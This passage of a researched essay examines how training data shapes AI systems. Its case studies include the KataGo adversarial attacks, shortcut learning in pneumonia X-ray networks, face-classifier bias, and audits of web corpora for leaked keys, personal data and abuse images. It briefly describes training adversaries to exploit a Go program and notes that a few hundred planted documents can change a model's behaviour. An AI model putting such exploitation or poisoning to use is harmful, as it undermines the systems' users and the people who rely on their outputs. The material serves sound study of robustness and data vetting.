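In the nine-round defence, researchers alternately trained an adversary to beat the program and the program to beat the adversary. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the program, won 42 per cent of games against it. All of these adversaries used rings, but they varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that such differences hardly matter to a human defender.

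Tseng and colleagues tested a rival explanation for the losses to ring attacks, the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, and its developer had once suggested that such a network might judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it also lost to ring attacks. They see self-play training as a likely remaining cause, because playing only against an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses does little to encourage exploration.

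They also found an attack that did not use rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. But its developer found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the rule. He thinks the training data contained many examples of this arrangement of stones but few in which the rule mattered, so the network learned to treat it as harmless everywhere.

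The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. One adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more training of this kind would make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical. They add that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

The narrow domain made KataGo's failures much easier to diagnose. The rules determine who won, experts can see what went wrong, and the developer could write down the missing positions and add them to training within weeks. The narrow domain helped much less with repair, because each new set of positions covered only part of a huge family. Knowing how KataGo's data was produced did not reveal the gap either. People had used and studied the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited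 these weaknesses before their team trained a program to look for them. The result is mixed for Aguirre's argument. KataGo never did anything except play legal Go, as he would predict, but people who relied on it to play well in every position were wrong.

### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

A network may learn to use a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the intended task. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues documented it in networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018).

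The 158,323 images came from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted cases as positive more readily, because a radiologist only had to mention pneumonia as a possibility.

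Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The network got its high score largely by telling the hospitals apart. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Networks trained on only Mount Sinai or only NIH images had scored 0.802 and 0.750, respectively, on their own hospital's images, so combining the data had hardly improved pneumonia detection within either hospital. But in the combined test, most images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and most without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai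 patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, would have scored 0.861.

The researchers then deliberately varied how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network appeared to improve but did worse on images from elsewhere. Because little else differed between the sets, this is stronger evidence that the data caused the behaviour than a comparison of finished products could give.

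A separate network, trained to identify the source of an image, was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the source, because the network could identify it from most individual regions of a typical image. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency images with no errors. Zech and colleagues later inspected the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored images from one type of scanner with inverted colours.

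The researchers could diagnose the problem because the dataset was small enough for them to look at images, count cases by hospital and train several networks on altered versions of the data. A team could hardly do the same with a web corpus. But the inverted colours show that people can overlook a cue in a dataset even when it is obvious once they look for it. Balancing the hospitals also requires knowing that the hospital matters, and it means discarding data. A network trained on the balanced set did worse in Indiana than one trained on the full, unbalanced set (0.732 against 0.815), though both numbers are uncertain because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there.

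Some shortcuts would go undetected even in a test at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues mention a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network might learn to recognise the tube, score well in every hospital, and miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Drawing the data from a more uniform source does not reliably prevent the problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The researchers had expected a dataset from a single region to contain fewer misleading cues, but networks trained on such a dataset also did well on its own images and poorly on others.

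### Unequal errors and the wrong target

A skewed dataset can also make a system work well for some people and badly for others. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The test used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. The three products misclassified between 6.3 and 12.1 per cent of all the faces. Error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8 per cent (Microsoft) to 34.7 per cent (IBM), but no product misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

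Photographs from some African parliaments were lower quality, so the researchers repeated the analysis on South African members only, whose portraits were consistent and sharp. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors in this group were on darker-skinned women.

Skewed training data is the likely cause, but Buolamwini and Gebru had to infer this because the companies did not disclose their training data. Two public collections of faces that researchers used for testing were 79.6 and 86.2 per cent lighter-skinned, and only 4.4 per cent of the people in one of them were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru add that skin colour may not be the whole problem, since it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were also rare in the training data.

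Here the narrow task made it easy for outsiders to find the fault. The software had two possible answers, so 1,270 photographs and a breakdown by group were enough to reveal it. The companies also responded fairly quickly. By August 2018 all three had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, although IBM's was still about 17 per cent. The companies may have added more varied faces, but outsiders could not tell what they had changed, because a secret dataset is hard to check whatever its size.

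Other systems fail because their developers trained them to predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra help. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Black patients had less access to care and therefore cost less, so at any given risk score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Because the software predicted cost, it would have been unfair even if all its data were accurate. Checking individual records would not reveal this problem, but comparing the scores with other signs of illness did. The remedy is to change what the software predicts, and the researchers later developed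 a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

The same article stresses that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. Case reports generally have this limit. Researchers chose these systems because they suspected a fault or because the fault would be instructive, so the cases don't show how often narrow systems fail. None of them compares a narrow system with a general one on the same job. A single well-documented case can still disprove a sweeping claim, such as the claim that superhuman average performance protects a system from simple blunders, or that a dataset for one task will teach only that task. Every failure in these cases also stayed within the system's task, which is a point in favour of narrow systems. The X-ray networks gave misleading scores for chest diseases,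 and the face classifiers gave the wrong one of two labels.

### Drexler's proposal to rely on services

These results bear on a proposal that predates current general-purpose models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI need not be a single mind that pursues goals. He describes it as a collection of services that each perform some task for people, and calls the full collection comprehensive AI services. It would be as capable as a general intelligence because one of its services would be developing new ones, so people could have a system built for any new need. He thinks developers can best achieve broad abilities by combining well-focused ones, and that general agents would add nothing compelling.

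Under Drexler's proposal, each service would have a bounded task, so people could define success and test for it, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with their portraits. Drexler also argues that developers could limit the information and resources available to each service and have some services check others.

He does not propose limiting the training data in the same way, though. His example of a safe and potentially superhuman service is translation, and he notes that translation systems already learned from open-ended text. He argues that extensive knowledge of the world can improve a translation and is compatible with a safe focus on the task. He is probably right about quality, but such a service would be narrow only in its task, while AlphaZero was narrow in both its task and its training data. If a translation service is trained on a web-scale corpus, its data is as hard to vet as a chatbot's.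 And because it outputs text, only its training objective and controls around the model would keep it to translation.

Performance is a practical objection to relying on specialised systems. GPT-2 translated poorly in 2019, but general-purpose models now do much of the translation, programming and mathematics that developers once built separate systems for. JetBrains, as noted earlier, followed a model for code completion with a general-purpose one. A company that limited itself to specialised systems could lose customers to one that did not.

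How much this matters depends on the task. In Go, a program can generate unlimited practice games, and the rules determine who won each one. Nobody has a comparable source of practice for writing good software, and training on the final task alone can fail, as the parity experiments suggested. Many specialised systems therefore start from broader ones. Even the pneumonia networks started with parameters learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, before being trained on X-rays. Like the pruned models described earlier, such systems may retain whatever they learned from broader data, even when they are used only for a narrow task.

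Another objection is that breadth may return when developers connect the services. Drexler's collection is meant to be general, so testing each service separately would not show how they behave together. He acknowledges this when he calls for more study of when a collection of services would avoid acting like an agent. Errors can also grow more serious as they pass from one system to the next. Buolamwini and Gebru describe how police may use face recognition to identify suspects, so a mistaken match could lead to a false accusation even though the software makes no legal decisions.

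Finally, a system can do great harm without leaving its task. Wang and colleagues warn that failures like KataGo's could have dire consequences in automated trading or self-driving cars. People can also deliberately misuse a system that works exactly as its developers intended. Drexler accepts that AI services could empower bad actors and even help people build dangerous general agents. Restricting a model to biology, for instance, does little to make it safe if its training data includes dangerous viruses, which is why some developers of protein models have left viral data out.

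## Tracing a general model's abilities back to its data

Zech and colleagues could explain their pneumonia networks by counting the cases at each hospital and training new networks on altered sets of X-rays. Researchers can rarely do the same with a general-purpose model, so they rely on two statistical methods. In the first, they count how often something occurs in a corpus and check whether the model does better on things that occur more often. In the second, they start from one of the model's outputs and estimate which training documents made it more likely.

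### Common and rare concepts

OpenAI's CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions to score how well a caption fits an image. Given a photograph and a list of possible names, it picks the name that fits best, although nobody trained it on that list. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and it can look like an ability to recognise things the model has never encountered. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested that impression in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* by counting how often concepts appear in the training data.

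They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 tests and searched for them in five public datasets of up to 400 million image-caption pairs. A pair counted as an example of a concept only if the caption mentioned it and tagging software also found it in the image. The researchers then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. Average performance rose with the logarithm of the count:

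performance ≈ a + b·log₁₀ n

Here n is the number of examples of a concept, and a and b differ between models and tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model recognises a concept with 100 examples 30 per cent of the time, and that b is 10 percentage points. The model would need 1,000 examples to reach 40 per cent, 10,000 to reach 50 and 100,000 to reach 60. The first 10-point gain requires 900 extra examples, and the third requires 90,000.

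If the relation holds, a bigger dataset from the same sources doesn't close the gap between common and rare concepts. Making the dataset ten times larger gives every concept about ten times as many examples, so in the illustration they all gain 10 points. Switching to another dataset may not help much either. Concept frequencies in four of the datasets had correlations between 0.63 and 0.97 with each other, even though their makers collected and cleaned the data in different ways. In all of them, more than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare.

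Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on the everyday photographs of ImageNet. The gap seemed to be smaller for larger models.

Models might score well on common concepts only because a dataset with many examples of a concept also contains near-copies of the test images. To check, the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a dataset of 200 million and tested models trained on the rest. Scores were substantially lower but still rose with the logarithm of the number of examples. Rarity may not explain every low score, since some rare concepts are animals that closely resemble other animals and may be hard to identify however many examples there are. The trend lines also average over many concepts with similar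 counts, so they can't show how well a model performs on any one concept.

Familiar objects can also appear in combinations that are new to a model. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested models on ordinary photographs whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. When the models had to find the right photograph for a caption, they did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. When they had to find the right caption for a photograph, they did slightly worse on the new combinations.

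The researchers could predict these results from the geometric mean of the individual objects' frequencies, which for two objects is √(f₁f₂). If one object has 10,000 examples and the other has 100, the geometric mean is 1,000, far below the ordinary average of 5,050, so a rare object lowers the prediction for the combination.

This is encouraging for predicting abilities from data, because a table of single objects would cover a vast number of combinations. But the task is easy. As Wiedemer and colleagues point out, a simple search engine could find a picture of two objects by searching for one and filtering the results for the other, without considering how they relate. They counted only tangible objects, and they expect it may be harder to predict how well models match several properties to several objects.

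### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of study much easier for language models. The researchers trained 16 models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on public text in a fixed order and saved 154 copies of each along the way. Anyone can therefore count how often something appeared in the text a given copy had been trained on.

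The researchers asked the models to add and multiply, with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. For each first number, they compared the average accuracy with how often that number occurred in the training text. A person who knows how to add should do about as well with 37 as with 20, but in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with frequency about 45 per cent of the way through training. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common tenth of the numbers and the least common tenth then widened.

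The correlation was largely absent from smaller models, which were trained on the same text but could hardly do the arithmetic. So the frequency of a number predicted success only in a model large enough to learn the task.

Frequency may not be the cause even in the large models. Numbers such as 10 and 20 are common in text, but they are also easy to multiply by. A better test is to change the frequency and keep everything else the same, as Biderman and colleagues did in a study of gender bias. They took copies of four models saved shortly before the end of training and repeated the last 7 per cent of training on the same text, with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. On a test of working out which person a pronoun refers to, the models' preference for stereotyped pairings of gender and occupation fell. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, switched to preferring the opposite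 pairings. The models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The experiment shows that word frequency can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that frequency explains the arithmetic results.

Cruder statistics about the training data also help predict a model's abilities. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tried to predict the test scores of 92 open language models, first from only the number of parameters and training tokens. Adding facts about the data mixture and the models' design reduced the error on every test, by 3 to 28 per cent. On a programming test, for example, the average error fell from 8.1 percentage points to 6.9. Models with more than about 20 to 25 per cent code in their data tended to do better at programming and worse at tests of language and common sense.

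Many developers had not fully disclosed their data mixture, so the researchers estimated it by having each model write thousands of texts from an empty prompt and sorting them by type. For models with documented mixtures, the estimated and documented shares of web text had a correlation of 0.92. The researchers stress that their study is observational, and that models trained on different data also differ in many other ways. They therefore trained several small models of their own on different mixtures, and the results largely confirmed the patterns for code and web text. Someone who knows the rough make-up of a corpus can predict a model's average scores somewhat better, but the average doesn't show which tasks the model will fail.

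### Estimating a document's influence

To find out what a single document contributed, researchers could in principle train the model again without it and compare the results. Nobody could afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions instead estimate the result from one trained model. If f is the log-probability that the model gives to a particular answer, the estimated effect of giving document x slightly more weight in training is

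influence(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

The slope ∇L(x) shows how the parameters would have to change for the model to predict the document better. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and multiplying by its inverse adjusts that change for how strongly the training data as a whole constrains the parameters. The slope ∇f shows whether the adjusted change makes the answer more likely. Without H⁻¹, this is the same calculation that shows whether a training step on one task helps with another. A document has a high influence if learning to predict it better would also make the model more likely to give that answer.

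In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the training data for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving linear equations.

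The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model, and for 30 per cent with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. But a keyword search of the sample found steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500.

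Many of the influential documents instead showed how to do the calculation. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for every slope question included some that gave the method in code or mathematics, such as a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned general procedures from documents that showed similar reasoning, rather than looking up stored answers.

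This is compatible with the Pythia result, because a model can learn a general procedure and still apply it less reliably to rare numbers. Ruis and colleagues don't claim that reasoning is independent of what is common in the data.

Their evidence that the models drew on a broad set of documents for mathematics has limits. Each document mattered less for mathematics than for facts, which suggests broad use, but the influence was not spread more evenly across documents. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents had a slightly greater share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, though this difference may be noise. The sample could also have missed a few rare documents that mattered a lot, although Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for something as common as subtracting and multiplying small numbers.

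The method is approximate, and the researchers ignored the models' fine-tuning data. To check the method, they used influence scores to choose examples to remove from a separate fine-tuning dataset. Retraining without those examples reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. This supports the method, but the test was on a much smaller scale than pretraining.

### French in an English corpus

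A model may need little material to learn a skill. Radford and colleagues found only 10 megabytes of French in GPT-2's corpus, while earlier systems that learned to translate without paired texts had commonly used about 500 times as much. GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU when translating into English but only 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically compiled dictionary. Radford and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's strong command of English, which suggests that the frequency of each language in the training data helps explain how well GPT-2 translated in each direction.

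Some of the French was also on pages that anyone sorting by language would correctly have labeled English, so a list of documents would not show it. One such page quoted someone who disliked the word "perfume" and thought the French "parfum" somewhat better.

Rathi and Radford (2026) return to this case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and conclude that models can learn abilities from short runs of tokens inside longer documents. They also cite earlier work with influence functions, in which the estimated influence of individual tokens varied widely within a single document. If they are right, whole documents are too coarse a unit for listing or filtering what a model can learn from.

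### Failures that word counts barely predict

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that counts of single words were not enough to predict how a model handles combinations, whereas the CLIP results had suggested that counts of single objects were. They used a synthetic task called SCAN, in which a model must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained small language models on between 4 and 80 per cent of the possible commands and tested them on new ones. Because they had the complete training data, they could count exactly how often each word appeared and how often each pair of words appeared together.

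Neither count predicted errors well. Across the 13 settings compared, the correlation between average frequency and a correct answer was never stronger than −0.13 for single words or −0.14 for pairs of words. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. All the correlations were negative, so commands made up of common words were, if anything, slightly more likely to fail.

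Lu and colleagues did better by examining how the models represent words. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. When the arrows for two words in a command pointed in similar directions, the model was more likely to confuse them. This measure beat both counts in 11 of the 13 settings, although its strongest correlation was only −0.28.

The researchers then trained models on identical data with different random seeds and kept 75 whose accuracy was below 99 per cent, with an average of about 98.6 per cent. If the data alone determined where these models failed, measurements from one model should have predicted another's errors as well as its own. On average, a model's own measurements predicted its errors slightly better. When the researchers ranked all 75 sets of measurements from worst to best at predicting a given model's errors, the model's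 own set came 42nd on average, compared with the 38th expected by chance. The effect is small and comes from a toy task, but it suggests that even a complete record of the training data would not be enough to fully predict which mistakes a model will make.

How the parts combine probably matters less for finding a photograph of two objects than for following a command. Finding the photograph requires little more than recognising both objects, whereas following a command requires applying the right operation to the right action. Real language models can also fail at this second kind of combination. Lu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and included some deliberately unusual ones. They kept only questions for which the model answered each step correctly when asked separately, but it still got about 78 per cent of the combined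 questions wrong.

### Why a list of contents is not a list of abilities

A model may not learn everything on a list of its training corpus's contents, as the rare concepts in CLIP's data and the small Pythia models' arithmetic show. It can also have abilities that the list doesn't mention. For example, the list would classify the JavaScript function as code, without showing that it helps a model answer plain-English questions about slopes. Models can even infer some facts that developers left out of the data.

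GPT-2 also seems to have learned to summarise from text that nobody had assembled as a summarisation dataset. Radford and colleagues got it to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", to the end. Without this cue, its score fell by 6.4 points. The model had presumably learned the convention from web pages where people wrote the abbreviation before a short summary. Its summaries were weak, scoring barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

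Both statistical methods also require someone to decide what to look for. Udandarao and colleagues took their concepts from existing tests, and an influence function starts from a particular answer. The methods can help explain an ability researchers already know about, but are much less useful for discovering one nobody has thought to test.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning

The CLIP, Pythia and Cohere models behind most of these results date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers studied them without reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. That kind of training has since become important. It is an open question whether the same frequency patterns hold after it, and either answer is plausible.

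*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as shifting probability among patterns of reasoning the model learned earlier. On that view, the original corpus still matters, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward it. A model that gets each step of a four-step problem right half the time will solve it in about 6 per cent of attempts, which gives training something to reinforce. If it gets each step right 5 per cent of the time, because the relevant material was rare in the corpus, it will succeed about six times in a million attempts. Reinforcement learning could then widen the gap between common and rare skills.

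It could also narrow the gap by giving a model a lot of practice on problems that were rare in its corpus. Word counts would then leave out the model's own attempts. AlphaZero's training data consisted entirely of such attempts.

Chess may also be a good place to study the question in language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, pretrained on games people played on the website Lichess in 2022. After fine-tuning, the models are trained by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move is correct. Because the games are on record, researchers could count how often each kind of position occurs in them and check whether the models are still weak on the rare kinds after reinforcement learning.

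## What inspections of web-scale datasets have found

Listing everything in a web corpus is hard because software picked nearly all of the documents and nobody has read most of them. Even with a complete list, nobody could predict exactly what a model will learn from the corpus. Researchers have nevertheless inspected several large public datasets, partly by searching them automatically and partly by reading small samples.

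### How developers build a general corpus

Most general corpora start with data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web and lets anyone download the copies. Software extracts the plain text from each page, and other programs select which pages to keep.

One well-documented example is C4, a corpus that Google researchers made to train a language model called T5. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules used to filter it. A page stays only if a language detector gives at least a 99 per cent probability that it is in English, it has at least five sentences, and it contains no word from a list of "bad" words. The software also drops any line that has fewer than three words or does not end with a punctuation mark. These and a few other rules cut the English text in one month's crawl from 1.4 trillion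 tokens to 156 billion, about 11 per cent of the original.

Many developers also use trained classifiers. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish trusted text, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages, and removed pages that differed too much from the trusted text. Others remove text that a classifier labels as toxic. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and also found developers who block particular websites or have people choose which sites to include.

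Another step removes duplicates by comparing a short fingerprint of each document, called a hash. Identical documents have identical hashes, but changing one character changes the hash completely, so this method misses near-copies. C4 contains no exact duplicates, but it contains pages from a phone-lookup site that differ only in the phone number.

Finally, developers mix the sources. Dodge and colleagues report that GPT-3's training mixture was 60 per cent filtered Common Crawl, 22 per cent web pages like those used for GPT-2, 16 per cent books and 3 per cent Wikipedia (figures are rounded). Developers often repeat sources they consider good, so a source's share of training can be much larger than its share of the collected text.

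All these steps involve choices, and testing every choice by training a full-sized model with and without it would cost far too much. GenLaw, a group that studies generative AI and the law, concludes that dataset creators make many of these choices without much validation. Small trial runs like the Marin team's help, but small models don't always respond to data as large ones do.

### The arithmetic of vetting

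A corpus of ten trillion tokens holds about 7.5 trillion words. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 250,000 years to read it all, and 2,500 years to read 1 per cent of it. MNIST, a standard dataset for recognising handwritten digits, has only 60,000 images. At five seconds per image, one person could look at all of them in about two working weeks, and GenLaw notes that researchers know which ones are mislabelled.

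Developers of general models have to rely on classifiers, whose errors add up when a corpus is large. If a corpus has N documents and a share u of them is unwanted, then

missed documents = N·u·(1 − c)

wrongly discarded documents = N·(1 − u)·w

where c is the share of unwanted documents that the classifier catches and w is the share of good documents that it flags by mistake. Take a billion documents of which one in a thousand is unwanted, and a classifier that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It misses 10,000 unwanted documents and discards about 10 million good ones. Only about 9 per cent of the documents it flags are really unwanted, because there were so many more good documents to begin with. People could check the flagged documents and rescue the good ones, but at one a minute this would take about 90 working years.

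A developer may accept losing 1 per cent of a corpus, unless the losses fall mostly on one subject or one group of people. The 10,000 missed documents may not matter much if the aim is to make a model somewhat more polite, but they matter more if the aim is to keep out material that does harm in small amounts, because a few hundred planted documents can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

A rate of one in a thousand is realistic for some kinds of unwanted material. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that the company Truffle Security searched the 2.67 billion web pages in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive for passwords and access keys that still worked. The company found 11,908 on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. One key appeared 57,029 times. Despite the title, the company scanned Common Crawl,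 not DeepSeek's own corpus, so the result describes the raw data that many developers use, before they filter it.

### Searching text corpora

Dodge and colleagues found that the website contributing the most text to C4 was Google Patents. More than a tenth of its patents came from patent offices that require filings in languages other than English, and Google uses machine translation for patents that have no English text. The text of some older patents had first been extracted from scanned pages by software, a process that introduces spelling errors and drops words. As a result, C4 contained some machine-generated text, although it was meant to hold natural English.

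C4 also contained parts of the tests that researchers use to measure language models. For five tests of text generation, between 2 and 25 per cent of the correct answers appeared in the corpus word for word. A model trained on C4 could copy those answers, and its score would then overstate its ability.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) extended this kind of inspection to ten corpora. The researchers' software counts each document's features, such as its length or source website, and lets users search for any phrase. About half of the documents in two of the corpora, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. In The Pile, the public corpus behind the Pythia models, nearly 1 per cent of documents were exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone had cut a set of mathematics exercises to that length. The researchers also looked for 82 published tests in four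 corpora. They did not find 67 of them, but RedPajama contained all the questions from one test and more than half of those from several others.

Researchers can therefore use software to answer many questions about a corpus that nobody could read, and the counting ran on a single large computer. But the quality of the answers depends on the definitions used. Three years later, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) searched The Pile again for personal information with improved detectors. Each team estimated how much it had found by checking a sample of the results by hand.

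| Estimated number in The Pile | Elazar and colleagues | Subramani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 19.8 million | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses (which identify computers on the internet) | 4.0 million | 4.4 million |
| Phone numbers | 38 million | 0.3 million |

The two estimates for phone numbers differ by a factor of more than 100. Many ten-digit strings are part numbers or book numbers, so the newer detectors check the surrounding words and whether the area code exists, but most of their phone-number results were still wrong. One false match was 2147483647, which is common in computer code and begins with the area code for Dallas. Elazar and colleagues judged 65 per cent of the phone numbers that the older detector found in The Pile to be real, while Subramani and colleagues put the figure near zero. Neither team checked how many real numbers the detectors had missed.

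Models can reproduce some of this information. Subramani and colleagues gave Pythia models the text that came just before each of 483 confirmed items of personal information in the corpus. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items exactly, including almost a fifth of the email addresses. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 per cent.

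### Text in less common languages

An English-speaking team may not notice that much of its multilingual dataset is useless. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check five public multilingual datasets. Some of the datasets contain text in single languages, and others contain pairs of sentences that are supposed to be translations of each other. The volunteers read up to 100 lines for each of 205 languages or language pairs and marked whether each line was in the right language and, where relevant, correctly translated.

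Fifteen of the 205 samples contained no correct sentences. In 44 of the 65 samples from CCAligned, a dataset of translated pairs, fewer than half of the sentences were correct. Common languages dominate a dataset's average, which can hide such problems. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, 93 per cent of sentences were correct when the researchers weighted each language by its size, but only 72 per cent when every language counted equally.

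One possible reason is that when a language is rare, even a detector with a very low error rate can collect more wrong pages than right ones. Suppose that 1,000 pages out of a billion are in a rare language, and that a language detector wrongly assigns one in 100,000 of the other pages to it. The collection for that language would contain about 10,000 wrong pages and at most 1,000 right ones.

The percentages are rough because the volunteers checked at most 0.002 per cent of the sentences in any dataset, concentrated on the smallest languages, and did not always know the language they were judging. But many of the faults were so obvious that people could spot them without speaking the language. The creators had mostly tested their datasets by training models on a few well-covered languages, and an hour or two of reading per language would have revealed the worst problems. Vetting a corpus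 completely is impossible, but the creators had not done even this brief, partial check. The team behind OSCAR, one of the datasets, revised its methods in response to the audit, though *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) still describes keeping a large multilingual corpus up to date by hand as very expensive.

### Private and illegal images

Reading a sample works well for finding faults that affect a large share of a dataset. For rarer material, researchers usually have software pick out what people should look at. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, did this with CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. They downloaded a random 0.1 per cent, or 12.8 million pairs, and had software read any text in the images.

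Researchers searched part of a web-scale dataset for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" and found 3,634 images that they could still download. Of these, 805 showed legible documents that were not obviously fake. The researchers looked for the people online and confirmed 168 by matching at least three details, such as a job title and a graduation year. From this they estimate that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 job-application documents from people they could identify this way. They also found credit cards, passports and children's birth certificates.

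CommonPool's creators used software to find and blur faces to protect people's privacy. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million faces. In the creators' own tests, the software found about 90 per cent of faces, which means it would miss about 100 million out of every billion.

The most serious finding concerns LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion captioned image links, parts of which were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023) searched it for images of child sexual abuse in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so software can look for matches without anyone viewing the images. Some of these hashes are designed to match even resized or slightly altered images. Thiel also used classifiers and looked for images similar to those already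 found, and outside organisations verified many of the new candidates.

The investigation found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images, or about one in 5.8 million. A random sample of a million links would probably have contained none. LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the dataset, had tried to filter out such material before releasing it.

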